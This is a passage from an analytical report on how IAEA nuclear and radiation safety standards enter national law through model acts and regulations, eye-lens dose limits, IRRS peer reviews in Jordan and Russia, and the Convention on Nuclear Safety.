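ERR News reported that the energy minister, Andres Sutt, has said the state does not plan to be the lead investor in a plant but has left open a minority stake. If it took one, the state would own part of a company that it also licenses. That would make it important to follow closely the model text's condition that the minister supervising the regulator should have no promotional role.

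### Scale and cost

Stoiber reports that the IAEA helped more than 50 states draft nuclear laws in the five years to 2003, or a little over ten a year. The pace seems to have changed little. Between July 2024 and June 2025 the Agency sent written comments on draft or enacted laws to 13 states and held 10 bilateral review meetings, according to its *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025). At 13 states a year, the Agency would need almost 14 years to review one law for each of its 180 members.

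The same report also gives a figure of 17 states, in a paragraph on nuclear liability. The IAEA does not explain the difference, but the two figures may count different kinds of help. The 13 states received comments on a particular law, while the 17 received assistance "in the development of national legislation", which could include workshops or other advice. For help with drafting itself, 13 is the safer figure.

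Training reaches more countries. In the same twelve months the Agency held ten national workshops on nuclear law, five regional and subregional ones, and nine meetings for decision makers, including parliamentarians. Its Nuclear Law Institute, a course that focuses particularly on legislative drafting, had 64 participants from 59 states at its twelfth session in September and October 2024. A new advanced course in Belgrade had 33 lawyers and officials from 29 states. Most participating countries sent one person to each course, and a ministry that loses its only trained lawyer has to start again.

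The IAEA's budget for this work is small. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots about €3.4 million a year to legal services, out of a regular budget of €442.1 million in 2026, and lists another €450,000 of legal work as unfunded. Member states allowed no increase for inflation, although the Agency expects requests for legal advice to keep rising. The €3.4 million also pays for legal work on safeguards, partnerships and the Agency's own administration, while technical cooperation projects fund some legislative assistance separately, so the cost of drafting help alone is unclear. The whole legal services budget is only about one and a half times what Estonia has set aside to start a single regulator.

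### Whether the templates displace local choices

Model texts could lead a country to accept choices it should have made itself. A ministry with one lawyer and no nuclear engineer can adopt a model article from the Handbook much faster than it can work out an alternative, and the expert who reviews its draft will measure it against the same body of standards. Requests for help are also not always entirely voluntary. Stoiber pointed out that suppliers and donors might withhold equipment or assistance from a state without adequate legal controls, and that unusual national rules could impede trade. A government facing these pressures may ask for advice because it needs an acceptable law soon.

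The IAEA can reply that states ask for the help, write the first draft and decide what to do with its comments. The model texts also leave many choices open. Estonia put its regulator in an existing agency and gave its parliament a vote on any plant, and the assistance prevented neither decision.

But Estonia is an easy case for this reply, because it has its own working group, an active opposition and stakeholders who sent in nearly 400 proposals. The reply is weaker for a small state whose parliament passes a technical bill without much debate. It depends on whether the country has people with the time and knowledge to disagree with the reviewer, and the offer of help does not by itself create them. Training might do so, but slowly, with one participant per country.

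Local choice can also make a law worse. The blanks in the model text let a country fit the regulator into its own system of government, but they also let a health ministry keep control of the body that inspects its hospitals. In that case, firm advice from the IAEA would protect patients and staff, even if it narrowed the ministry's choices. The case for letting the state decide is much stronger for the form of an act or the role of parliament than for the inspector's independence.

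## Model regulations and the path of a dose limit into national rules

A nuclear act can set up a regulatory body and forbid anyone to use a radiation source without permission. It usually leaves the details to regulations, such as how much radiation a nurse may receive in a year, which machines need a full licence and what an inspector should check. The IAEA publishes model texts for these regulations too.

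### Why an act is not enough

Parliaments amend acts slowly, but the numbers in radiation protection change when the science does. The IAEA's *Model Regulations for the Use of Radiation Sources*, published in December 2013, therefore advises legislators to set the basic duties and leave the detail to regulations.

The Agency also wants control to match the risk. Someone who starts an activity with minimal risk only has to notify the regulator. A riskier activity requires registration, and one with a significant risk requires a licence, which the regulator grants after reviewing an application. An act can create these three categories, but somebody still has to decide whether a dentist's X-ray machine requires notification or registration.

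Without regulations, the regulator would have to write every rule into individual licences. Two clinics with identical machines might then get different conditions, and the clinic with the stricter ones could reasonably complain. Inspectors would also struggle, because they can only check clinics against existing rules.

A country that wants radioactive sources has a further reason to issue regulations. Mroz, Reber and colleagues at the IAEA report in *Why an Effective National Regulatory Infrastructure Is Essential* that a Board resolution makes the supply of sources through the Agency conditional on a working national regulatory system consistent with the standards. This condition is broader than Article II of the assistance agreement, which covers only the assisted operation. Even so, the Agency reports in its *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* that its review missions still identify a need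 to establish safety regulations and licensing processes in some countries.

### What the model regulations contain

The Agency has offered texts of this kind for more than 25 years. Its *Organization and Implementation of a National Regulatory Infrastructure* (1999) was an interim report issued for comment. The 2013 volume covers radiation sources in medicine, industry, research, agriculture and education, and the waste they produce, but leaves out reactors and the rest of the nuclear fuel cycle. It supplements the model texts for acts in the 2010 Handbook.

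The model has more than a hundred articles and fills about 85 pages. Fifty articles deal with radiation protection and safety, 25 with waste, one with transport and four with emergencies. The IAEA calls the opening general provisions probably the most important part, because they give the regulator broad powers for situations not foreseen in the detailed rules.

A Safety Requirement already uses "shall", but a court could not enforce it as it stands. To make it enforceable, drafters have to name who must act, cite the legal power behind the rule and set a starting date. The model regulations have blanks for the regulator's name, the authorising act and the starting date. Article 1 lets the regulator postpone compliance for a user who asks in writing and gives a proper justification, so a hospital with an old machine could get time to modify it. Notes in italics explain the choices to drafters,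 who can delete the notes from the final text.

The IAEA warns that countries cannot simply copy the model into national law and should treat it as a "catalogue of examples". A regulator first has to check each article against the national act, which may use different names for a licence or give inspectors narrower powers. The regulator then selects the articles for activities that exist in the country, sets the thresholds and consults the users. The IAEA may also offer to review the draft against its standards, as it does with acts.

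Rwanda's *Regulation on Waste Management*, issued by the utilities regulator RURA, mixes borrowed and local wording. Its definition of a safety assessment has the long, formal style of an IAEA glossary, but it defines a radionuclide in everyday language, as an unstable form of an element that "releases radiation as it breaks down". It defines radioactive waste as any waste with radionuclide concentrations above levels that the regulator establishes, so a hospital also needs to find those levels to tell whether a box of used syringes counts.

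### From the Commission's recommendation to a worker's badge

Dose limits start with the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), which recommended in 1990 that workers receive no more than 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year, averaged over five years, and no more than 50 mSv in any one year. For members of the public, it recommended a limit of 1 mSv a year on top of natural background radiation, which gives most people 2 or 3 mSv a year. The IAEA used these limits in the 1996 edition of the Basic Safety Standards and kept them in the 2014 edition, GSR Part 3. The limits do not apply to patients, whose doctors have to weigh the dose against the benefit of the treatment.

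The five-year average is harder to apply than it looks, because an employer needs a worker's dose records for the whole period. Suppose a radiographer receives 45 mSv in her first year and 25 mSv in her second. Both doses are under the annual limit of 50 mSv, but she has used 70 of the 100 mSv allowed over five years, so she can receive only 30 mSv over the next three. If she changed hospitals after the first year, the new hospital needs the old one's figures, or the regulator needs a national dose register.

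The wording of the average also matters. For the eye lens, the ICRP recommended averaging over defined five-year periods, while the European directive on radiation protection, according to *Summary of the European Directive 2013/59/Euratom*, counts any five consecutive years. If the periods are fixed, a worker could receive 50 mSv in each of the last two years of one period and each of the first two years of the next, a total of 200 mSv in four years, without breaking the limit. If any five consecutive years count, the five-year total cannot exceed 100 mSv. A regulator who copied "20 mSv averaged over five years" without saying which five years would leave the employer to choose.

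A regulator can also refer users directly to the standard. Thailand's regulator, the Office of Atoms for Peace, has a web page that refers readers to the IAEA's list of valid standards and highlights GSR Part 3. This approach takes almost no effort and is always up to date. But the page is only guidance, so an inspector who wanted to penalise a hospital for exceeding a limit would need a limit in Thai law.

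### How quickly a new eye-lens limit spread

The dose limit for the lens of the eye is a good test of how quickly a revision reaches national rules, because it changed sharply. Radiation can cloud the lens, causing a cataract, and the 1996 Basic Safety Standards allowed workers a dose of 150 mSv a year to the eye. Studies then suggested that much lower doses could cause cataracts. In April 2011 the ICRP lowered the threshold dose for cataracts that impair vision to 0.5 gray (about 500 mSv for X-rays) and recommended an annual limit of 20 mSv, averaged over five years, with at most 50 mSv in one year. A doctor receiving 20 mSv a year would reach the threshold in 25 years, compared with little more than three years at the old limit.

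The IAEA included the new limit in the 2014 edition. The European Union also adopted it in its 2013 directive, which gave member states until February 2018 to comply, almost seven years after the ICRP's statement.

Japan took ten years to adopt the dose limit for workers' eyes. According to *The impact of the 2020 diagnostic reference level revision*, the country's Radiation Council set up an expert committee in 2017 to assess the radiation dose to workers' eyes and how to measure it. A second committee began work on amending the regulation in 2018 and reported in September 2019. The government promulgated the amendment on 1 April 2020 and brought it into force in April 2021. Japan spent three years studying what the change would involve before amending the rule, though no treaty or assistance agreement obliged it to adopt the limit.

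The best survey comes from the International Radiation Protection Association, a federation of professional societies. *Report of IRPA task group on issues and actions taken in response* (Cantone, Ginjaume and colleagues, 2020) analyses 34 sets of answers to 27 questions sent to the societies in January 2019. A few sets came from regional societies and covered several countries. In 27 of the 34, the country intended to adopt the 20 mSv limit. Three had no plans to change the old limit, and one country had no limit for the eye at all, though it required doctors who operate under X-ray guidance to wear two badges.

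| Region | Sets of answers | Intended to adopt 20 mSv | Had badges calibrated for the eye lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2, covering ten countries | 2 | None reported |
| Americas | 6 | 2 | None reported |
| Asia and Australasia | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Europe | 18 | 17 | 10 |

Europe's high figure reflects the directive much more than the IAEA's influence, which the Americas test better. Six countries there answered (Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Guatemala, the United States and Uruguay), and four had not confirmed that they intended to adopt the limit. Even if Canada and the United States were among those four, at least two Latin American countries had not confirmed it either, eight years after the ICRP's recommendation and five after the IAEA's revision.

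The survey probably makes adoption look faster than it was. Professional societies answered the questions, and most regulators did not take part. An intention to adopt a limit is also not yet a regulation. Africa's perfect score comes from two societies answering for ten countries, none of which reported having badges calibrated to measure the dose to the lens.

The shortage of badges is a bigger problem than the limit itself. An ordinary badge worn under a lead apron shows almost nothing about the dose to the eyes, which the apron does not cover. Doctors who thread instruments through blood vessels under X-ray guidance stand close to the beam and are the group most likely to exceed the new limit. Only two of the 27 countries that answered a question on cost expected it to be high or very high. Respondents more often worried about getting staff to wear eye dosemeters, expecting trouble with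 this in 17 of the 34 sets of answers in the whole survey. Cantone and colleagues also received reports of workers who were afraid to wear one in case it showed a dose above the limit.

Japan has had similar trouble with ordinary badges. *Effect of a law amendment on dosimeter wearing in medical radiation workers* cites a survey in which 90 percent of Japanese radiologists wore their badges at least 80 percent of the time, against 45 percent of orthopaedic surgeons and 36 percent of doctors in gastrointestinal medicine. Japanese law already required employers to make staff wear the badges. If a surgeon leaves the badge in a drawer, the recorded dose is zero and the hospital will appear to comply with any limit.

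Regulators in richer countries are still working on these questions too. The Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly industrialised countries, collected answers from 24 organisations in 15 countries for *Successes and Challenges to the Approaches Identified Through a Survey of Regulators*. The organisations identified several areas where they would benefit from a common approach.

If well-staffed regulators need seven to ten years, an assisted country that has to amend its regulation is unlikely to be faster. Meanwhile, because Article II of the assistance agreement applies the standards as revised, the government has to apply the 20 mSv limit to an assisted radiotherapy unit from the time of the IAEA's revision. Staff in the same hospital's X-ray department might remain under a national limit of 150 mSv for years.

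### The United States keeps its own limits

The United States receives no technical assistance under the agreement and is outside European law, so it can decline to adopt a revision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allows workers a whole-body dose of 50 mSv every year and sets no separate five-year limit. An American worker can legally receive 250 mSv in five years, two and a half times the limit in the Basic Safety Standards. The limit for the public is 1 mSv a year under both the NRC rules and the Standards.

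The NRC's limit for the eye lens was still 150 mSv a year in 2020, according to *Occupational Eye Lens Dose Over Six Years*, a study of staff at an American cancer centre. By then, the US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements had recommended lowering it to 50 milligray, which is about 50 mSv for X-rays. The council agreed with the ICRP that the old limit was too high but chose a less strict replacement, and the NRC had adopted neither limit. A country with its own scientific councils and a large regulator has less need of the IAEA's numbers than a country with only a few radiation specialists.

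The gap between American rules and the IAEA's standards may grow. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the NRC to revise its regulations and reconsider its radiation limits, with final rules due by November 2026. The order criticised the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose adds some risk in proportion to its size, and the principle of keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable. The Basic Safety Standards depend on both ideas. If the NRC abandoned them, American rules would differ from the IAEA's in their reasoning as well as their numbers.

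### Software and drafting courses

A dose limit in a regulation has little effect if the regulator does not know who has a radiation source. Mroz and colleagues list the records a regulator should be able to retrieve, including registers of sources and X-ray machines, workers' doses and training, accidents and stocks of waste. The IAEA developed the Regulatory Authority Information System (RAIS) to help regulators manage this work, and sometimes supplies the servers to run it. In the twelve months to June 2025, the IAEA held regional courses on the current version, RAIS+, in Rio de Janeiro, Athens and Castries, Saint Lucia.

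RAIS probably influences national practice as well as recording it. Mroz and colleagues write that a regulator's database has to match the country's categories of sources and types of authorisation, and RAIS allows each country to customise it. A new regulator that has not yet settled its categories must do so to set up the system, and the easiest choice is to keep the ones the software offers. Because the IAEA designed RAIS to agree with its standards, a small regulator can end up following those standards by filling in the software's forms.

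The IAEA trains officials to write the rules themselves. *Interregional Training Course on Drafting Regulations* (Zhang, 2026), a letter inviting governments to nominate candidates, announces a course in Addis Ababa from 23 November to 4 December 2026. It will teach participants from countries starting nuclear power programmes to prepare regulations on the safety of nuclear power plants. The IAEA runs the course through a technical cooperation project, so a country can learn to write its reactor rules from the organisation whose standards it will probably use as the source. The IAEA has also collected accounts from countries that have already planned and issued such regulations, so newcomers can learn from their experience.

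Countries that use radiation only in medicine and industry get other kinds of training. In July 2024 regulators from Latin America and the Caribbean attended a workshop in Montevideo, held in Spanish, on authorising and inspecting radioactive sources. A course for new regulators ran in Accra from May to July that year. Under Rays of Hope, the IAEA's programme to expand cancer treatment, its staff also help regulators finish new regulations and check that equipment and procedures meet the standards. The same project then covers both regulations and equipment, and this is probably the most effective time to ask a government for both.

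### What small regulators lose by copying

The IAEA kept the 2013 model simple for the countries likely to adopt it. It excluded complex nuclear facilities and concentrated on common uses of radiation, so the model is not designed for large programmes. Its 85 pages are still a lot for a regulator with three inspectors to apply.

A country can easily copy a dose limit. A cataract develops the same way in Kigali and Tokyo, and a small regulator has no reason to think it could work out a better number than the ICRP. Procedures, such as how to monitor a workplace or what records to keep, are harder to copy because they depend on the laboratories and staff a country has.

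The IAEA distinguishes two ways to write these procedures. A performance rule states a goal, such as "adequate" monitoring, and leaves the method to the user, while a prescriptive rule specifies the instrument, the place and the frequency. Performance rules need experienced inspectors who can judge what is adequate. Prescriptive rules are easier to inspect but need experienced drafters, and they go out of date sooner. A small regulator often has neither kind of staff, so it is sensible to copy a prescriptive rule that an experienced drafter wrote. Copying becomes a problem when the rule requires, for example, monthly readings from a laboratory that the country does not have. Users then learn that they can break the regulations without consequences, and they may break the important ones too.

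Countries that copy the model regulations can also copy their mistakes. The IAEA's editorial staff did not edit the 2013 volume, and it contains errors. The scope paragraph of Article 3 applies the regulations to the use of radiation sources "other than in accordance with these Regulations". Those words would make sense in a prohibition, but here they literally limit the rules to people who break them. The volume's earlier chapter on regulations and guidance says that the model does not cover natural sources, while Article 3 covers materials with more than 1 becquerel per gram of uranium or thorium, so a fertiliser plant could argue either that the rules cover it or that they don't. A lawyer who read the article closely would catch both errors, but a ministry that fills in the blanks to meet a delivery date could easily pass them into law.

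A less visible drawback of copying a dose limit is that the regulator misses what it would have learned by drafting one. Japan's committees measured doses and consulted specialists for three years before the limit changed, and by the end the regulator knew which doctors would have difficulty complying. A country that copies the limit could gain some of this knowledge by asking its hospitals, before the rule takes effect, how many of their staff wear a dose badge.

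## Reviews that compare a country with the standards

A country can copy its act and regulations from the IAEA's model texts and still have a regulatory body that rarely inspects hospitals. If a government asks, the IAEA will send a team of foreign regulators to review both the rules and the regulator's work. Its main review mission, the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), began in 2006. The team compares the country's laws, regulations and regulatory body with the safety standards and lists changes for the government and the regulator to make.

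These reviews also take place in countries that receive no assistance. Russia and the United Kingdom have not signed the assistance agreement, but both have hosted review missions.

### Preparing for a review

The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018) describes a process that takes four to seven years from the first request to the follow-up mission.

| Usual time | Step |
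|---|---|
| 2 to 3 years before the mission | The government sends the IAEA a formal request |
| 12 to 18 months before | IAEA staff explain the process at a meeting, if the country wants one |
| 6 to 9 months before | The team leader and an IAEA coordinator meet the regulator for about two days and agree the scope |
| At least 2 months before | The country sends its self-assessment, an action plan and supporting documents |
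| Mission | The team spends 9 to 15 days in the country |
| Within 2 months of the country's comments | The IAEA aims to issue the final report |
| 2 to 4 years after the mission | A smaller team returns to check progress |

The IAEA can suggest a review to a state that it thinks would benefit, and can send a draft proposal, but the state still has to make the request.

A full review has ten compulsory subjects, including the government's own duties, the regulator's independence and staffing, licensing, inspection, enforcement and the content of regulations. The main standard used is GSR Part 1, the Safety Requirements on the legal and regulatory framework. Of its 36 requirements, 13 concern the government, 21 the regulatory body and two international cooperation. All the agencies that share responsibility for regulating radiation take part. For example, the United Kingdom's review in October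 2019 involved 15 British regulatory bodies, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

The country makes the first comparison itself. The IAEA provides free software called SARIS (Self-Assessment of the Regulatory Infrastructure for Safety), with a set of questions for each subject and references to the relevant standards. The questions cover whether a rule exists and whether the regulator uses it. Officials answer them, analyse the answers and write an action plan with deadlines and the people responsible. This can take nine months or longer, and because the IAEA's review is in English, many countries have to translate their answers and the relevant parts of their laws. If the material is too poor to review, the IAEA can postpone the mission.

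The self-assessment may do as much as the visit to spread the standards, because a country's officials have to go through the requirements one by one and write down where their system falls short before any foreign expert arrives.

### What the team does in the country

A review team usually has 12 to 21 experts and is led by a senior regulator. Nobody from the host country can be a member. The IAEA chooses the experts in consultation with the host and tries to avoid conflicts of interest.

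The reviewers read documents, interview officials and watch the regulator at work. On a site visit, they might follow the country's inspectors around a hospital or a research reactor to assess how the inspectors do their job, not the safety of the site. They also talk to the hospital or operator, preferably without the regulator in the room, so that a hospital physicist, for example, can speak freely about how often inspectors come and whether they know what to look for.

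The team meets every evening to discuss what it has seen, and the host's liaison officer normally attends. The officer's presence helps the reviewers correct misunderstandings early, but it may make them less blunt. The team leader tells the hosts at the start that the mission is not an inspection or an audit.

### How a requirement becomes a task

Each finding in a review report has to cite a standard. The IAEA gives reviewers a form with fields for the observation, its basis in the standards and the resulting advice. The examples below are invented.

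| Type of finding | Observation | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The health ministry manages both the hospitals and the people who inspect them | GSR Part 1, Requirement 4, on the regulator's independence | "The government should separate the inspectors from the management of hospitals" |
| Suggestion | Each inspector writes reports in a different format | A Safety Guide on the work of regulatory bodies | "The regulatory body should consider using a standard report form" |
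| Good practice | The regulator publishes inspection reports within a week, in three languages | GSR Part 1, Requirement 36, on communication | Other regulators can copy the idea |

A recommendation means that the country does not meet a Safety Requirement because its arrangements are missing, incomplete or badly applied. A suggestion is an idea for improvement and can be based on a Safety Guide. According to the IAEA's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the reviews, a good practice must go beyond what the standards require.

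Reviewers word their advice more softly than the standards behind it. A requirement that uses "shall" leads to a recommendation that uses "should", and a guide that uses "should" leads to a suggestion that uses "should consider". But the IAEA tells reviewers that every "non-compliance" with a Safety Requirement leads to a recommendation, even though the state never had to comply. Each recommendation must also name who should act. Once the team has settled its advice, the host can correct facts in the report but cannot change the recommendations.

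Latvia received such a recommendation in 2019, when a review team told its government to include all the IAEA's safety fundamentals in a national policy and strategy (Dalton, 2019, *IAEA Calls For Development Of Waste Management Policy*). Requirement 1 of GSR Part 1 covers this kind of policy and strategy. The Safety Fundamentals do not bind Latvia, but its ministers now had a written request to adopt all of them.

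Reviewers also compare the numerical limits in national regulations with the standards, so a country that still allowed workers an eye dose of 150 millisieverts a year should receive a recommendation to lower it. The country's target then stays fixed for a few years, because the follow-up team judges progress on the original findings against the editions that were in force at the first mission, even if the IAEA has since revised them. Under the assistance agreement, by contrast, a government's duties change with each revision.

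The government still decides what to do with the list. The team leader is also supposed to make sure that the recommendations are realistic, which could tempt the team to ask for less than the standard requires. For example, the team might recommend giving the existing office its own budget instead of setting up an independent regulator.

### Jordan in November 2026

Jordan has a research reactor, uses radiation in medicine and industry, and is considering small nuclear power reactors. Its first IRRS mission ran from 14 to 25 June 2014. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to The Hashemite Kingdom of Jordan* (2014) covered sources in hospitals and industry, transport and emergencies, among other subjects. A follow-up team visited in October 2017. The IAEA said that Jordan had significantly strengthened its framework but would still have trouble finding enough qualified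 staff as it prepared for nuclear power.

Jordan's regulator, the Energy and Minerals Regulatory Commission, held the preparatory meeting for a new review on 25 October 2025, the state news agency Petra reported in *Jordan Prepares for IAEA Comprehensive Regulatory Review Mission on Nuclear Safety* (2025). The mission took place from 2 to 10 November 2026, with 12 experts from 12 countries and three IAEA staff. Ramzi Jammal of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission led it.

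The team found a "well-established regulatory framework", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reviews Jordan's nuclear regulatory framework* (2026). It praised seven things, including the regulator's teaching of children about radiation safety, its mapping of radon (a natural radioactive gas) in places that are hard to reach, and its work with industries that handle naturally radioactive material. It also listed four areas for improvement:

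- the regulator's management system
- the consistency and effectiveness of its core work
- some specific safety requirements and regulatory arrangements
- its records and record-keeping

The item on core work is the most serious, because it concerns how well the regulator does its job, and copying a text cannot fix that. The public summary is too general to show whether the problem is in licensing, inspection or enforcement. The full report, which the IAEA expected to deliver in about three months, should show which, since reviewers have to cite a standard for each finding.

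### Russia in October and November 2026

The review of Russia ran from 25 October to 6 November 2026. The Pakistani regulator Faizan Mansoor led 26 experts, according to RusCable's *Александр Новак принял участие в совещании миссии МАГАТЭ* (2026). The programme covered 11 subjects, including drafting regulations, licensing and assessing safety cases, with visits to five operating sites. The previous mission was in 2013.

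The 17 countries represented included China, India, Egypt, Turkey and Hungary, all of which have contracts for power reactors with Russia's state nuclear company. Deputy Prime Minister Alexander Novak told the opening meeting that Russia also helps partner countries set up their own nuclear regulation. A regulator from a customer country does not work for the company that buys the reactor, and may have good reason to want Russian regulation to be strict. Still, the choice of countries makes it more important for outsiders to see the evidence behind the findings.

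The mission identified five good practices and gave recommendations to the regulator, Rostechnadzor, according to *Эксперты МАГАТЭ отметили прогресс России в обеспечении ядерной безопасности* (2026) in the weekly Аргументы и Факты. Karine Herviou, who heads the IAEA's safety and security department, told a press conference that Russia met the safety standards at a fairly high level.

The news agency ПРАЙМ, in *МАГАТЭ* (2026), quoted her accurately but claimed in its headline that Russia ensures the safety of its nuclear plants at a high level. The mission had reviewed how Russia regulates its plants, and five site visits could not have established how safe the plants themselves were.

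### Advisory missions and narrower reviews

A full review is a heavy burden for a regulator with a handful of staff, though reviews can vary in size. Malta has no nuclear facilities, and only six foreign experts and two IAEA staff carried out its review in May and June 2026, according to The North Africa Post's *Morocco in IAEA Experts Mission Assessing Malta Nuclear Safety Standards* (2026).

The IAEA also offers a lighter service, an advisory mission on regulatory infrastructure for radiation safety and nuclear security (RISS). It is for states that want to set up or improve their regulation of radiation sources. Covering safety and security together makes sense in a small country, where the same few officials often have to prevent both accidents and thefts. A RISS mission visited Bogotá in March 2025 as part of a project to develop regulatory infrastructure.

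Other services deal with a single subject. From 7 to 16 February 2026, nine months before its full review, Jordan hosted an appraisal of radiation protection for workers, as Petra reported in *EMRC Hosts IAEA Expert Mission to Assess Occupational Radiation Protection* (2026). In an earlier security mission to Jordan, IAEA experts advised on detecting radioactive material that was no longer under regulatory control, for example because of theft.

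Review findings can lead to more assistance. In the twelve months to June 2025, the IAEA used the results of reviews, expert visits and self-assessments to prioritize technical cooperation events. A country's action plan can also include requests for training, documents or inspection equipment. A regulator in an assisted country therefore has a reason to welcome criticism, because a finding that its inspectors lack instruments strengthens its case for getting some, and it can also show the finding to its own finance ministry.

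### What the reviews change

The number of findings is a poor measure of their effect. The IAEA (2024) warned readers of its report on the United Kingdom not to compare the number of findings between countries, and it repeated the warning in a report published by a Latvian government agency (IAEA, 2024). A country with power reactors has more to review than one that uses radiation only in hospitals. Teams also merge repeated findings, so a single recommendation may cover a weakness that affects licensing, inspection and enforcement.

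The share of findings that a follow-up team closes is more useful, but it can overstate progress. The team can close a finding because the work is complete, because there has been progress and the team is confident that the country will finish, or because the finding no longer applies, for instance after the government has reorganised the regulator. A bill waiting for a vote in parliament might qualify for closure on the second ground, even though parliament could later reject it. A closure rate that combined these cases would not show how many laws had changed.

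In Japan, a finding led more clearly to a new law. An IRRS team that visited in January 2016 recommended that the government reform its nuclear inspection system and give inspectors free access to sites. Parliament amended the reactor regulation act in April 2017, and the new inspection system started in April 2020. This was much faster than Japan's ten-year adoption of the eye-lens limit, even though the inspection reform also needed an act of parliament.

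It is hard to know how much credit the review deserves for a reform like this. Teams verify the country's self-assessment, and the IAEA asks them to acknowledge when a recommendation was already in the country's action plan. In those cases the regulator knew about the problem before the team arrived. A foreign recommendation can still help by giving ministers a reason to find parliamentary time for a change their officials already wanted.

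The standards have always bound the IAEA's own operations, but an IRRS team first examined the Agency's internal radiation safety regulator in 2024, 18 years after the programme began offering reviews to states. The team called the system well-established and recommended improvements.

### How much control the host keeps

Hosts have a good deal of control over a review. The most serious weakness is that the IAEA cannot send a team without an invitation, and a state that neglects safety may never ask for a review. The countries most in need of a review may also be the least able to prepare for one. Lighter advisory missions help with preparation, but they do not make a reluctant government ask. The prospect of more help gives an assisted country some incentive to do so.

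The host can also limit the scope. The United Kingdom hosted three IRRS missions before its first full review in 2019, as Nuclear Engineering International noted. If a mission would leave out important agencies or facilities, the IAEA now offers it only as a "limited scope" review, so a host cannot easily present a partial review as a complete one.

Choosing the date matters less. With two or three years' notice, a regulator can correct weak regulations before the team arrives, which serves the purpose of the review. Notice is a bigger problem for site visits, because a regulator can pick its best inspectors for the day. Interviews with licence holders are a partial check on this. Long gaps between missions are also a concern. The IAEA considers a ten-year cycle good practice, but Jordan waited more than 12 years between its initial mission and its next full review, and Russia went 13 years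 without a mission of any kind.

The host also decides, for the first 90 days, whether anyone beyond the team and the relevant IAEA staff can see the report. After that the IAEA publishes it unless the host specifically asks to keep it restricted. Officials may speak more frankly if the report can be kept secret, but it is hard to justify keeping recommendations from the people the regulator protects.

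Without the report, the public has little more than the announcements, which tend to sound alike. In autumn 2019, a week apart, review teams described both the United Kingdom and Latvia as committed to strengthening their regulatory frameworks for nuclear and radiation safety, although the two countries have very different nuclear programmes. Only the detailed findings could show how their problems differed. If Russia asks the IAEA to restrict its report, outsiders will know that the team found five good practices but will not be able to check what it told Rostechnadzor to change.

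## Treaties, European law and transport codes that carry the same standards

A country can adopt the IAEA's standards without receiving any assistance. It may have joined a treaty that requires a nuclear regulator, belong to the European Union, or want ships and aircraft to carry its radioactive material. Anyone who credits assistance with a country's radiation law has to account for these routes first.

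### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Article 7 obliges each party to maintain a legal framework with national safety requirements, licensing, inspection and enforcement, and to ban operating a plant without a licence. Article 8 requires a regulatory body with adequate powers, money and staff, and an "effective separation" between its functions and those of any body that promotes nuclear energy.

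These duties resemble the safety standards because they rest largely on principles from a 1993 Agency publication, *The Safety of Nuclear Installations*, as the IAEA (2024) explains in a booklet on the Convention. The treaty later made the main ideas of that voluntary text binding.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety covers only the main ideas of the IAEA standards. Its preamble, in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on Nuclear Safety Text* (1994), commits the parties to the application of "fundamental safety principles for nuclear installations rather than of detailed safety standards". It mentions international safety guidelines only as a source of guidance. Article 15 requires parties to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable and within "prescribed national dose limits", but each party sets its own limits. A party could keep the old eye-lens limit of 150 millisieverts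 a year and still meet the requirement to have a prescribed limit.

The Convention also covers only land-based civil nuclear power plants and the storage and treatment facilities on their sites. Hospitals, factories and research reactors fall outside it. Of the 98 parties in April 2026, 37 had plants that were operating, under construction or permanently shut down. The rest have no plants for Article 7 to govern, and the parties' reporting guidelines only encourage them to describe their legal framework, regulatory body and emergency plans.

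Governments enforce the Convention mostly by questioning one another. Each party writes a national report for a review meeting, normally every three years, and the others comment on it. Parties that disagree about what the Convention means must consult each other at a meeting, and the text doesn't provide for arbitration. The assistance agreement is stricter on paper, since either side can take a dispute to a tribunal.

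The IAEA's safety standards have a role in national reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. In the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding National Reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023), the parties accept the Agency's Fundamentals and Requirements as a basis for deciding what counts as a high level of safety, and say that a report "could" refer to them. A government that wants to show other regulators that it meets Article 7 will find the standards a convenient measure, but it can use another one.

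### The Vienna Declaration and the 2026 review meeting

After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention that would have tightened the rules on plant design and required upgrades to existing plants. The parties could not agree on it, and in February 2015 their diplomatic conference instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which is not legally binding. The Convention's closest link to the IAEA safety standards is the declaration's third principle, under which national requirements for preventing accidents and limiting their consequences are to take the relevant standards into account.

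The parties also asked the Director General to send the declaration to the Commission on Safety Standards, so that its committees could work the technical content into the standards where appropriate (IAEA, 2015). The treaty had drawn principles from the Agency's publications in 1994, and in 2015 its parties were proposing principles for the Agency's standards.

The review meeting of April 2026 added little. According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026), the parties recalled that the declaration should continue to guide them and confirmed "continued alignment" with it in their national reports. The summary mentions the Agency's standards only in its account of the opening speech, where Director General Rafael Grossi listed them with peer reviews and technical assistance as forms of support for states. The debates over individual national reports are confidential,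 so the summary is a poor guide to how closely any country's rules match the standards.

It is a better guide to participation. Thirteen parties submitted no national report, 11 did not attend, and 33 asked no written questions. The 13 included Angola, Benin, Bolivia, Cambodia and Mali, and none of them has a nuclear power plant. A small regulator in a country without reactors can be excused for not finding time to report. Bangladesh, which is building its first plant, has less excuse for being one of the three parties that did not answer the questions put to them.

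Treaty review is therefore weakest in the kind of country where the assistance programme is most active. The IAEA's 2022 brief lists better access to assistance as a possible benefit of joining the Convention for states with limited resources. The Agency also uses its technical cooperation projects, including legislative assistance, to encourage states to join the nuclear treaties. When an assisted country joins the Convention and passes an act within the same few years, it may be impossible to separate the treaty's influence on the act from that of the assistance.

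### Spent fuel and waste

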